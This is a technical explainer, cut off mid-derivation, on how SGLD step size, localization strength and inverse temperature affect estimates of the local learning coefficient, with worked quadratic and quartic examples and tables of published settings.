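# Choosing SGLD step size, localization strength and inverse temperature when estimating the local learning coefficient

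## What the estimator computes and which settings it needs

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate a neural network's loss landscape is around a particular choice of weights. The landscape is degenerate when many nearby weights give almost the same loss, as is usually the case around a trained network. A lower LLC means more degeneracy. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameters produce the same predictions.

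Lau, Furman and colleagues defined the local learning coefficient (LLC) in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) and showed how to estimate it for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Much of the work since then follows a network through training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints of two small transformers and found that most of the stages in the LLC curve coincided with changes in the models' structure or behaviour. The estimate comes from a random walk that starts at the trained weights, and it depends on several settings the user must choose, including the step size, the strength of the pull back to the start, and the temperature.

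### The volume of low-loss parameters

Call the trained weights w* and write L(w) for the loss at any other weights w. Inside a small ball around w*, collect every w whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than a threshold δ, and let V(δ) be the volume of that set. As δ goes to zero, the volume shrinks like a power of δ:

V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. In some landscapes the right side has an extra factor (log 1/δ)^(k−1), where the whole number k is the multiplicity. This factor disappears when k = 1. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of additional bits of information needed to halve an already small error.

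For a single weight with L(w) = w², the loss stays below δ when w is between −δ^(1/2) and δ^(1/2), an interval of length 2δ^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With L(w) = w⁴, the interval has length 2δ^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Reducing δ by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the quadratic interval by a factor of 100 and the quartic interval by a factor of 10. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes 0 because its interval doesn't shrink with δ. Contributions from independent directions add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and a network whose loss has an independent quadratic term for each of its d weights has λ = d/2.

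λ does not depend on how steep the loss is. The loss 100w² has the same λ as w², because the factor of 100 changes the constant c but not the exponent. λ is also not always a sum over weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example (u + v)², which has two weights but λ = 1/2, because equal and opposite changes in u and v leave the loss unchanged.

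### From a volume to an average

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a million dimensions. The estimator measures an average instead:

λ̂ = nβ ( E[L(w)] − L(w*) )

Here L is the mean loss over a dataset of n examples, which approximates the loss over the whole data distribution, and E is an average over random weights near w*. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly these weights are concentrated where the loss is low. Because β always appears multiplied by n, the user effectively sets nβ, even when a paper gives only β (Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n).

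The one-weight examples show why the product gives the right number. If w has probability density proportional to exp(−nβw²), it is Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), so the mean of w² is 1/(2nβ) and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴, the mean loss is 1/(4nβ) and the product is 1/4. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) briefly derives the general case. The logarithm of the density's normalizing constant contains the term −λ log(nβ), and differentiating this logarithm shows that the mean loss exceeds L(w*) by about λ/(nβ). A multiplicity k above 1 lowers the estimate by (k−1)/log(nβ), which shrinks slowly as nβ grows and is still 0.14 at nβ = 1,000 for k = 2.

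On a real network the density exp(−nβL(w)) would spread over all of weight space, other minima included. Lau and colleagues therefore add a quadratic pull towards w*, which gives the localized posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² )

The localization strength γ sets how tight the pull is. In a direction where the loss is flat, this distribution is Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√γ, so a weight typically moves by 1 when γ = 1 and by 0.1 when γ = 100. The pull is an imperfect substitute for the ball in the definition, because the theorems concern a bounded neighbourhood and a Gaussian is unbounded. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, acknowledge that their own experiments depart from the theory in this way. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the substitution still recovers the true λ under certain conditions on γ, but they leave both the proof and the conditions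 to future work.

### One step of the sampler

The draws come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh published in 2011. It starts from a continuous random motion, the Langevin diffusion, which drifts towards higher probability while noise jostles it, and which has the desired distribution as its stationary distribution. Cutting time into steps of length ε makes the motion computable. Replacing the gradient over the full dataset with a gradient over a small random batch makes it cheap. For the localized posterior, the update is:

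w ← w − (ε/2) [ nβ ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*) ] + N(0, ε)

where L_m is the mean loss on a minibatch of m examples and N(0, ε) is Gaussian noise of variance ε, independent for every weight.

A chain begins at w*. At each step the program picks a minibatch, records the network's mean loss on it, and computes the gradient of that loss by backpropagation. It multiplies the gradient by nβ, adds γ times the displacement from w*, subtracts ε/2 times the sum from the weights, and adds the noise. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, ε was 0.0003, so the noise moved each weight by about 0.017 per step. Each step also subtracted 0.01 times the gradient and moved the weights 1% of the way back to w*.

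When the chain ends, the program discards the burn-in, averages the remaining losses, subtracts L(w*) and multiplies by nβ. The first recorded loss is L(w*), and the loss usually rises from there as the noise spreads the weights out, so including the burn-in in the average would lower the estimate.

The formula uses the loss over all n examples at every draw, which would require a full pass through the dataset each time. Lau and colleagues instead reuse the minibatch loss already computed for the gradient. This loss is noisy but right on average if each batch is chosen at random, independently of the current weights. In practice they shuffle the data once and work through it in fixed segments, so the independence is only approximate. Hoogland and colleagues tried the estimate with either the gradient's minibatch or a freshly sampled one, and in both cases batch size made a negligible difference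 over the range they tested.

Minibatch losses are safe to use when estimating the mean loss, because their noise averages out, but not when estimating its variance. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) estimates a related quantity from the variance of the loss along the chain. At one checkpoint of a small image classifier, minibatch noise made up an estimated 77.5% of the raw variance. Cai therefore evaluates the loss on separate batches, several per draw, and subtracts the noise.

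Even for the mean, L(w*) must be computed on the same data as the other losses, because the estimator multiplies any mismatch by nβ. An offset of 0.001 in the loss adds 0.07 to the estimate at nβ = 67, and 72 at nβ = 72,000.

### The full list of settings

Both of those values of nβ come from published work. The table lists every setting a user has to choose, with the values used for Lau and colleagues' largest deep linear networks (multilayer networks without nonlinearities, whose coefficient is known exactly) and for Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer.

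| Setting | What it controls | Deep linear networks, about 100 million parameters | Regression transformer, about 50,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | Length of each step and variance of the noise | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| nβ | Weight on the loss | about 72,000 | about 67 |
| Localization strength γ | Pull back towards w* | 1 | about 67 |
| Batch size m | Examples per gradient | 500 | 1,024 |
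| Chain length | Steps per chain | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Burn-in | Early steps discarded | 45,000 | 1,000 |
| Number of chains | Independent runs from w* | 1 | 10 |
| Data for the gradients | Landscape that the chain explores | 1 million synthetic examples | about 1 million synthetic examples |
| Data for the losses | Landscape that the average measures | same minibatches | same minibatches |

Current software treats the last two rows as separate choices. *DevInterp*, a Python library maintained by Snell, Wind, Snikkers and colleagues (2026), takes one dataset for sampling and a list of "observables" on which it records losses. The step size is called `lr`, and nβ is called `n_beta`. The library's introductory example sets `lr` to 0.001 and `n_beta` to 30, with four chains of 200 draws. It sets neither γ nor the burn-in, so anyone who copies it gets the defaults for both. The library can also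 record only every few steps, and it can hold most of the weights fixed and sample just one attention head, which amounts to estimating the coefficient of a smaller model.

### Settings that define the target and settings that affect accuracy

The only numerical settings in the formula for the localized posterior are nβ and γ, so they determine the average over it once the centre, the loss and the data are fixed. The step size, batch size, chain length, burn-in and number of chains affect only how well a finite computation approximates that average. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* sorts the settings the same way, and notes that γ "stabilizes runs but changes the target".

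The two groups of settings need different treatment. If halving ε and doubling the chain length changes the estimate, at least one of the runs was inaccurate, and the user can keep refining until the estimate settles. If doubling γ changes the estimate, both runs may still be accurate, because they estimate averages under two different distributions. More computation will not make those averages agree. Even an exactly computed average may differ from λ, and longer chains do not reduce that difference. Ji and colleagues state that the average tends to λ as nβ grows without limit, provided that the volume law holds in the region where the draws lie.

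In practice the line is less clean, because a chain that stops early has not yet reached its target. The deep linear networks in the table are a case in point. Multiplying 50,000 steps by a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸ gives a total running time of 0.001, while a pull of strength γ = 1 needs a time of order 1 to take hold. Along a flat direction such a chain has spread by only about 0.03, against a standard deviation of 1 in the distribution it nominally samples. There the step size and the chain length did the localizing, and γ hardly acted at all. (The estimates came out close to the known coefficients all the same.)

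Theory gives little help in judging how accurate a chain is. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the usual convergence guarantees for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this assumption when N is greater than 1. Users therefore have to check accuracy by inspecting the chains from each run.

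### Converting between conventions

Papers write this sampler in several ways, and a number copied from one into another can be off by a factor of two or by far more. The safest course is to ignore the names and read three multipliers off the update as the code performs it. Suppose that it has the form:

w ← w − a ∇L_m(w) − b (w − w*) + Gaussian noise of variance s

Matching the terms with the SGLD update above gives ε = s, nβ = 2a/s and γ = 2b/s.

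Papers parameterize the sampler differently. Cai uses a step η with noise variance 2η, writes t for nβ, and expresses the localization strength as a radius h. Ji and colleagues write τ for nβ and also use a radius, r, but they first rescale each weight by the typical size of the weights in its tensor. Their r is therefore a fraction of a weight's usual magnitude, and the matching γ in ordinary coordinates differs from tensor to tensor. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a variance σ² in place of γ. Hoogland and colleagues swept over εnβ/2 and εγ/2, which are the multipliers a and b.

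| Notation | ε | nβ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step η, noise variance 2η, radius h (Cai) | 2η | t | 1/h² |
| τ and radius r (Ji and colleagues) | – | τ | 1/r², in rescaled weights |
| Variance σ² (*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*) | no single value | nβ | 1/σ² |
| a = εnβ/2 and b = εγ/2 (Hoogland and colleagues) | ε | 2a/ε | 2b/ε |

Halving ε while holding the rescaled settings a and b fixed doubles both nβ and γ, so a test of the step size done this way also changes the target distribution. The third row has no step size because that study, like *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), uses a preconditioned form of SGLD. This adapts the step separately for each weight, so no constant factor converts its step size into the ε of plain SGLD.

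The units of the loss also matter, because nβ multiplies the loss. If a program sums the loss over K token positions instead of averaging it, nβ must be K times smaller. For regression, squared error and the negative log-likelihood differ by a factor of 1/(2σ²), where σ² here is the variance of the output noise.

Hoogland and colleagues' paper also contains misprints. One version of the update lacks the minus sign on the gradient and has γ halved, and the tables give the rescaled temperature as εβ/2n where the text has εβn/2. The tables' formula would put nβ for the regression transformer near 7 × 10¹³, while the text's formula gives 67. Even 67 is uncertain, because the paper also states the rule nβ = m/log m, which yields 148 at this batch size. For the language models, the row labelled εγ/2 contains 300 and 200. These must be values of γ itself, because a chain that moved by 300 times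 its displacement at every step would diverge. For the two-layer model, the text gives γ as 100.

Hitchcock and Hoogland print the minibatch gradient with its sign reversed. Lau and colleagues use γ first for the radius of a ball and later for the strength of the pull, so a larger γ loosens the localization in the first case and tightens it in the second. Their appendix also recommends a step-size check whose formula assumes noise variance 2ε, unlike their main update, so anyone using that update has to substitute ε/2 for ε in the check. Where a paper's code is public, reading it resolves such questions faster than reading the text does. A reversed gradient is easy to notice within a few steps because the loss keeps rising, but a chain looks normal when γ is off by a factor of two.

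## What exact calculations show about each setting

For a few simple loss shapes, algebra gives the exact number that SGLD would return, including the errors from a finite step size and a finite chain length. A quadratic valley is the easiest because every distribution involved is Gaussian. A flatter valley and a plain slope are also tractable, and they react differently to the same settings. Numbers below without a named source are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

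### A quadratic direction

Take one weight x, measured from w*, with loss hx²/2, where h is the curvature. The localized posterior is proportional to exp(−ax²/2), with

a = nβh + γ

From here on, a means this total stiffness and not the gradient multiplier that shared the letter above. The distribution is Gaussian with variance 1/a, so the mean loss is h/(2a) and the estimator returns:

λ̂ = nβh/(2a) = ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

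Every direction with positive h contributes 1/2 to the true local learning coefficient. The localization pull lowers the estimated contribution by a fraction γ/(nβh + γ). At nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the estimate is 0.484 for a direction with h = 1 but only 0.115 for one with h = 0.01. It falls to half the true value at h = γ/(nβ), which is about 0.03 here.

The pull acts exactly like a Gaussian prior centred on w*. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) derives the tempered posterior for a Gaussian mean, which has variance 1/(nt + 1/v), where t is the inverse temperature and v is the prior variance. This equals 1/a when h = 1 and γ = 1/v.

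In a network whose loss is quadratic, the estimate is the sum of contributions from the principal directions of curvature. Directions with curvature well above γ/nβ contribute about 1/2 each, and those well below it contribute almost nothing. The cutoff between them is gradual, which causes trouble when there are many weak directions. Suppose that 1,000 directions have curvature h = 1 and a million have h = 0.0001. At nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the sharp group contributes 484 and the weak group 1,496. Raising γ to 10 changes these to 375 and 150, so the total drops from 1,980 to 525, while the true value is 500,500 throughout. Whether the estimate is stable over a range of γ therefore depends on whether the network's curvatures leave a gap around γ/nβ.

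When γ is much larger than nβh in every direction, the estimate becomes nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures, which is the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Doubling the loss then doubles the estimate, even though it would not change the LLC. A very large γ therefore turns the LLC estimator into a standard flatness measure. Lau and colleagues note that perturbing the weights with plain Gaussian noise of variance σ² also measures this trace, multiplied by ½σ².

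Some published settings are close to this regime. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, nβ and γ are both about 67, so a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.25 to the estimate instead of 0.5.

### The step size

On the quadratic loss, each SGLD step multiplies x by 1 − εa/2 and adds noise of variance ε. The variance V stops changing when V = (1 − εa/2)²V + ε, which gives:

V = (1/a) · 1/(1 − εa/4)

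A finite step therefore inflates both the variance and the estimate by a factor of 1/(1 − εa/4). *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh, 2015) derives the same expression for a one-dimensional Gaussian. The inflation is 5% at εa = 0.2, 33% at εa = 1 and 100% at εa = 2. At εa = 4 the variance becomes infinite, and beyond that the chain diverges because each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. The paper puts the limit at εa = 2, where x starts to change sign at every step. Between 2 and 4 the chain still converges, but to a distribution with more than twice the correct variance.

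Cai checked the formula by simulating the loss x². For εa = 0.2 and 0.4, the formula predicts estimates of 0.526 and 0.556, and five runs averaged 0.528 and 0.555.

The limit applies to the sharpest direction. For nβ = 30, γ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the chain diverges if any curvature exceeds about 133. For the regression transformer's settings, the threshold is about 198. The other directions have much smaller values of εa, and the step size barely affects them, so the estimate gives poor warning of instability. If the sharpest direction of a network has εa = 3.6, it contributes about 5 instead of 0.5, which is hard to notice in an estimate of several hundred. A further 12% increase in ε makes the same chain diverge. For a network with a few sharp directions and many gentle ones, the quadratic calculation predicts that the estimate will barely move as ε rises and then suddenly explode.

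### Chain length as a form of localization

Every chain starts at w*, where the variance is zero. After T steps on the quadratic loss, and with a small step, it has grown to:

V(T) ≈ (1 − exp(−εaT))/a

The variance settles over about 1/(εa) steps, so it settles sooner in stiff directions. With nβ = 30, γ = 1 and ε = 0.001, this takes about 32 steps for h = 1 and about 770 for h = 0.01. A chain of 200 steps with no burn-in would give an average contribution of 0.41 for the first direction and 0.014 for the second. Most of the second direction's shortfall comes from the pull, since even an endless chain would give only 0.115. The short chain reduces that 0.115 by almost nine-tenths.

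For a direction in which the loss is flat, a = γ. If γεT is large, the variance reaches 1/γ. If γεT is small, the variance is only εT, as it would be with no pull at all. A chain of T steps thus behaves roughly as if its localization strength were

γ_eff ≈ the larger of γ and 1/(εT)

The table applies this rule to published settings, including those for ResNet18, an image classifier that Lau and colleagues studied.

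| Model | γ | 1/(εT) | What sets the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, about 1,000 parameters (Lau and colleagues) | 1 | 200 | Chain length and step size |
| Deep linear networks, about 100 million parameters (Lau and colleagues) | 1 | 1,000 | Chain length and step size |
| ResNet18, 3,000-step chains (Lau and colleagues) | 1 | 1,667 | Chain length and step size |
| Two-layer language model (Hoogland and colleagues) | 100 | 5 | γ |
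| One-layer language model (Hoogland and colleagues) | 300 | 1.7 | γ |
| Regression transformer (Hoogland and colleagues) | 67 | 0.7 | γ |

In the first three rows, raising γ from 1 to 10 would barely change the estimate, but that would not show that the estimate is robust to localization. Doubling the chain length would be a better test, because it halves the effective localization. Lowering ε to avoid divergence tightens the localization unless the chain is lengthened to match.

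For chains that drift into regions of lower loss, Lau and colleagues recommend a smaller step, a shorter chain or a larger γ, and warn that the first two risk under-exploration. Under the rule, all three changes raise γ_eff.

Even when a chain is long enough to settle, choosing the step size ε involves a trade-off between bias and random error. Vollmer and colleagues bound the mean squared error of an average over T steps by a constant times ε² + 1/(εT). The first term is the squared bias, and the second is larger when the chain contains fewer independent draws. The bound is smallest when ε shrinks like T^(−1/3), so making the chain eight times as long halves the optimal step size and roughly halves the typical error. The bound doesn't give the constant for a particular network.

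### Minibatch noise

Minibatch gradients add noise that the target distribution doesn't account for. If the gradient for a single example has variance σ² along x, the minibatch gradient has variance σ²/m. The update multiplies that gradient by εnβ/2, so the extra noise has variance ε²(nβ)²σ²/(4m). Relative to the injected noise, whose variance is ε, this is:

ρ = ε(nβ)²σ²/(4m)

On the quadratic loss, minibatch noise adds to the injected noise, making the settled variance 1 + ρ times its value with exact gradients. Minibatch noise therefore raises the estimate. Vollmer and colleagues also derive this term and propose shrinking the injected noise to compensate, but the user would have to estimate the covariance of the gradient noise to do this.

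The ratio ρ becomes easier to interpret in one common case. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model matches the data distribution, the variance σ² of the single-example gradient equals the curvature h. Then

ρ = (εnβh/4) · (nβ/m)

The first factor is essentially the step-size error from before, and it must stay below 1 for the chain to be stable. The second factor, nβ/m, is the ratio of the minibatch error to the step-size error. In ordinary Bayesian inference β = 1, so this ratio is n/m, which is usually in the hundreds or more. This fits the remark in *Quantifying the mini-batching error in Bayesian inference for Adaptive Langevin dynamics* (2021) that minibatch bias dominates the bias from the finite time step. It also fits *The True Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017), which reports that errors on a Gaussian toy model grow very large unless the squared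 dataset size times the step size, divided by the batch size, is around 1. With that study's 10,000 examples and step size of 10⁻⁵, each batch would need about 1,000 examples, a tenth of the data.

The same factor is about 145 for the largest deep linear networks, where nβ is about 72,000 and m is 500. Those networks avoid most of the penalty because Lau and colleagues generated the training targets from the network itself, without adding noise. At w* the network fits every example exactly, so the gradient on each example is zero and σ² starts at zero. A language model trained on real data does not fit every example exactly, so the accuracy of those runs is weak evidence that an equally large nβ would be safe there.

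### Where β = 1/log n comes from

Lau and colleagues took their inverse temperature from Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. Watanabe wanted the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model and its prior assign to the whole dataset. Statisticians use it to compare models, but it is expensive to compute. For large n it is approximately

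nL(w₀) + λ log n

where w₀ is the best parameter. The average total loss under a posterior at inverse temperature β is approximately

nL(w₀) + λ/β

The two expressions agree when 1/β = log n. One average at β = 1/log n can therefore be used in place of the free energy, and Watanabe called it the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). The paper also proves that, for any dataset on which the loss is not constant, exactly one β between 0 and 1 makes the average equal the free energy, and that this β times log n tends to 1 as n grows.

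The value β = 1/log n is special for estimating the free energy, but not for estimating λ. The LLC estimator subtracts nL(w*) from the average, which leaves λ/β, and then multiplies by β to recover λ at any β. Watanabe's expansion holds for β = β₀/log n with any positive constant β₀. By a corollary, λ can also be calculated without a baseline loss, by dividing the difference between the averages at two temperatures by the difference in 1/β.

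Even for the free energy, the match is only asymptotic. Friel and colleagues computed the exact matching temperature for a Gaussian mean, using 100 simulated datasets at each of four sizes from 50 to 10,000. It was typically far from 1/log n for the smaller datasets and approached it as n grew. A wider prior made the WBIC less accurate. With a prior of variance 1 centred one unit away from the truth, the error was large at n = 10,000 and grew with more data. For singular models, Imai's *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) notes that the expected WBIC lacks a term of size (k − 1) log log n, where k is the multiplicity.

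Watanabe's expansion gives a reason to keep β small. If the model can represent the true distribution, the randomness of the training set adds an error to the estimate of λ whose typical size is at most about √(λβ/2). For λ = 100 and n = 1 million, this bound is about 1.9 at β = 1/log n, and it would be about 7 at β = 1 if the formula still held there. The theory therefore requires both a small β and a large nβ, and many values satisfy both. Hoogland and colleagues' rule of thumb is to make β as large as possible, up to 1/log n.

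### Sampling at a higher temperature

At β = 1/log n, nβ equals n/log n, which grows almost in proportion to dataset size. It is about 72,000 for a million examples and 48 million for a billion. Hoogland and colleagues explain that this becomes impractical because a larger nβ forces a smaller ε, and the gradient term eventually overwhelms the injected noise. The user then needs larger batches to reduce the gradient noise and longer chains to explore.

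In the quadratic case, stability keeps ε below about 4/(nβh), where h is the largest curvature. If ε shrinks to hold εnβ constant, the minibatch ratio ρ still grows in proportion to nβ/m. Going from a million to a billion examples would then require batches about 670 times as large to keep ρ the same. Directions with enough curvature to outweigh the localization pull need no extra steps, because their settling time depends on εnβh, which hasn't changed. A flat direction needs 1/(εγ) steps, which is also about 670 times as many.

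Hoogland and colleagues instead recommend nβ = m/log m, which gives about 22 for batches of 100 and 148 for batches of 1,024, whatever the dataset size. The factor nβ/m becomes 1/log m, or 0.14 for batches of 1,024. Under the likelihood assumption above, minibatch noise at this setting causes a smaller error than the finite step size does.

A lower nβ also reduces the random error from measuring losses on minibatches. If the minibatch loss fluctuates by 0.01 and the chain averages 5,000 independent batches, the error in the estimate is about 10 at nβ = 72,000 and 0.02 at nβ = 148.

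Under this rule, changing the batch size also changes the target distribution, so anyone testing the effect of batch size has to hold nβ fixed by hand.

Sampling at a higher temperature (lower nβ) also makes the estimate less sensitive to directions with low curvature. A direction counts for half its true value when its curvature is γ/(nβ). With γ = 1 and a fully settled chain, moving from nβ = 72,000 to 148 raises this threshold from 0.000014 to 0.007, and directions with curvature between the two values largely drop out of the count. The correction for multiplicity also grows, and for k = 2 it lowers the estimate by about 0.09 at nβ = 72,000 and by 0.20 at nβ = 148.

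No theorem determines how to balance these effects at a given n. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, argue that Watanabe's two-temperature method has no established criterion for choosing the best β and that its accuracy is highly sensitive to that choice. Their alternative keeps β = 1/log n and replaces the baseline with the training loss of the posterior's averaged predictions. It had lower bias and variance in their tests on a Gaussian model and a mixture of two Poisson distributions. Those models have only a few parameters, and the method needs a second posterior average at β = 1, where sampling a large network is even harder. The same objection still applies to the LLC, since a user can report nβ and show how the estimate changes with it but cannot derive the right value.

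### A quartic direction

For the loss x⁴, the true contribution is 1/4. The pull now competes with a force that is very weak near the centre, and the estimate has no formula as simple as the quadratic one. Integration by parts does give an exact identity. For any loss proportional to |x|^p,

λ̂ = (1 − γ·E[x²])/p

Without the pull, this is 1/p, which matches the quadratic result when p = 2. For the quartic, E[x²] without the pull is about 0.34/√(nβ), so γ starts to matter once it is comparable to √(nβ). For a quadratic direction, the corresponding scale is nβh. The following table gives the estimates from a fully settled chain with a very small step.

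| nβ | γ | Quadratic, h = 1 | Quadratic, h = 0.01 | Quartic, x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.484 | 0.115 | 0.235 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.375 | 0.015 | 0.140 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.115 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 0.484 | 0.115 | 0.140 |
| True value | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Multiplying nβ and γ both by 100, from the first row to the fourth, leaves both quadratic estimates unchanged but cuts the quartic estimate from 0.235 to 0.140. Keeping γ/nβ fixed is therefore not enough to make two runs comparable when the landscape is degenerate. The quartic estimate stays fixed when γ/√(nβ) does, and no single rule for scaling γ with nβ keeps both kinds of estimate fixed. In the first row, the quartic direction appears to contribute twice as much as the weak quadratic one, although it truly contributes half as much.

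Many directions are neither purely quadratic nor purely quartic. The loss 0.005x² + x⁴, for example, is quadratic close enough to x = 0, so its true contribution to the LLC is 1/2. With no localizing pull, the estimate is about 0.25 at nβ = 30 and 0.39 at nβ = 72,000. At nβ = 30 the draws spread so widely that the quartic term dominates, and the estimate is close to the 1/4 that a pure quartic would give. A chain run at low nβ measures the shape of the loss at the distance it reaches, which can differ from the limiting shape that defines the LLC.

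A pair of weights with loss u²v² shows how slowly that limit can arrive. This loss is zero along both axes, has λ = 1/2 and has multiplicity 2. Cai solved it exactly for a pull centred on the crossing point. In the notation used here, and for nβ much larger than γ², the estimate is approximately

½ − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577)

At nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the estimate is 0.32. Reaching 0.45 with the same γ requires an nβ of about 54 million. The estimate also depends only logarithmically on γ, so a sweep over moderate values of γ could look like a plateau even though every estimate was well below 1/2.

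### A centre that is not a minimum

All the examples so far have w* at the bottom of a valley. Suppose instead that the loss near w* is a plain slope with gradient g. The localized posterior is still Gaussian with variance 1/γ, but its mean shifts downhill by nβg/γ. The average loss there is lower than the loss at w*, and the estimator returns:

λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ

Cai gives this formula and shows that an estimator based on the variance of the loss returns the same amount with a positive sign, although a slope has no curvature for either estimator to measure.

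At nβ = 30 and γ = 1, a gradient of length 0.1 contributes −9 to the estimate. This effect grows with the square of nβ, while each quadratic direction contributes at most 1/2, so the estimate is far more sensitive to a leftover gradient at large nβ than at small nβ. At nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1, a gradient of length 0.01 would produce an estimate of about −520,000 if the chain reached equilibrium. A chain with total running time εT = 0.001 would move only a small part of the way downhill and give about −260. For a short chain, 2/(εT) replaces γ in the formula because the mean moves at half the rate at which the variance settles.

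Real centres usually have both slope and curvature. For the loss gx + hx²/2, the estimate is:

λ̂ = nβh/(2a) − (nβ)²g²(nβh + 2γ)/(2a²)

With nβ = 30, γ = 1 and h = 1, the total falls below zero once the slope g exceeds about 0.18. The minimum is then only 0.18 away from the centre, and its loss is 0.016 lower. When the pull is weak, the second term is nβ times the drop in loss from the centre to the minimum. A smaller slope reduces the estimate without making it negative, so a positive value does not prove that the centre is a minimum. Trained checkpoints can be far from a minimum, and Cai's checkpoint-referenced estimates averaged −3,161 after one epoch of training on handwritten digits.

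A direction that curves downwards is worse. With h = −0.01, nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the quadratic formula gives −0.21. If nβ|h| exceeds γ, the total stiffness a is negative and the quadratic model has no stationary distribution. The chain then accelerates away from w* until the real loss surface bends upwards again. Raising nβ without raising γ can therefore make the chain escape from a saddle point, even though a lower temperature might seem likely to prevent this.

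### Where the calculations stop applying

The quadratic formulas assume that the curvature is the same everywhere the chain goes. In a neural network it changes along the path, so a step size that is stable at w* may be unstable a short distance away. The curvature also changes in the quartic, where at nβ = 30 and ε = 0.001 the chain diverges if x ever exceeds about 5.8, although x is typically only about 0.25. A network has many more ways of reaching a steep region, and knowing the curvature at w* isn't enough to choose an ε that is safe for all of them.

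General theory only partly covers the non-Gaussian case. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) describes the same pattern there: fixed-step SGLD settles on a distribution biased by both the step size and the minibatch noise. Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, bound the size of that bias, but they require the negative log-density to curve upwards by at least some fixed positive amount in every direction. The number of steps in their guarantee grows as this minimum curvature falls. In a degenerate network, the loss has almost no curvature along the flat directions, so nearly all the curvature there must come from the localization term, whose strength is γ. The assumption fails wherever the loss curves downwards more strongly than the localization term curves upwards.

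Cai tried to repeat the variance calculation for u²v² but could not get an exact step-size correction this way, because the equation for the average of u²v² involves the average of u²v⁴. Cai therefore measured the effect of step size by simulation at nβ = 10,000. Increasing the step size a hundredfold from a small value raised the mean estimate from 0.30 to 0.45, compared with a calculated target of 0.43. At a step size ten times smaller than that starting value, the mean estimate was 3.3.

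That jump contradicts the rule that short chains underestimate the coefficient. Cai started the chains at u = v = 0.2, where nβ times the loss is 16, and measured losses relative to the true minimum of zero. With the smallest step, the loss was probably still falling when the run ended. Short chains underestimate when they start at their point of lowest loss and the loss there is the baseline.

The minibatch result also depends on the loss being quadratic. In a Gaussian example, Paulin and Whalley replace steady gradient noise with rare, very large spikes of the same variance. The chain's stationary variance stays the same, so the LLC estimate for a quadratic direction wouldn't change either. But the stationary distribution does change, and this would affect the estimate for a quartic direction, where the loss depends on the fourth power of x and rare large displacements count for much more.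 Two networks with the same ρ can therefore have different minibatch errors.

The direction of each error is predictable only near a true minimum. There, strong localization and a short chain lower the estimate, while a large step size and minibatch noise raise it. These errors can cancel, so matching a known coefficient at one setting doesn't show that each error is small.

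## Reading the sampling chains: loss traces, divergence and negative estimates

Nobody knows all the curvatures of a real network, so a user must judge a run mostly from its output. The basic record is the loss trace, which plots the loss against the SGLD step within a chain. Near a true minimum, a healthy trace starts at L(w*), rises as the noise spreads the weights out, and then levels off about λ̂/(nβ) above its starting value.

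Lau and colleagues recommend adding steps until the loss stops increasing. They warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a large underestimate. This happens in the earlier example with 1,000 directions of curvature 1 and a million of curvature 0.0001. At nβ = 30, γ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the sharp directions settle within about 100 steps, which ends the steep part of the rise, but the weak directions take thousands of steps. At step 200 the trace is already much flatter, but the loss has covered only 38% of its eventual rise.

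Minibatch noise can hide the rise. With λ = 100 and nβ = 72,000, the plateau is only 0.0014 above the starting loss, so minibatch fluctuations of 0.01 would hide it. At nβ = 148, the same plateau is 0.68 above the starting loss and easy to see. Averaging the trace over chains or blocks of steps makes a small rise or drift visible.

### The running estimate

Hoogland and colleagues plot a second curve, the LLC estimate that the chain would return if it stopped at each step. After t steps this is:

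λ̂_t = nβ ( (1/t) Σ L(w_s) − L(w*) ), summing over s = 1 to t

Multiplying by t turns the right side into a plain sum of nβ(L(w_s) − L(w*)). The first t − 1 terms of that sum equal (t − 1)λ̂_(t−1), so:

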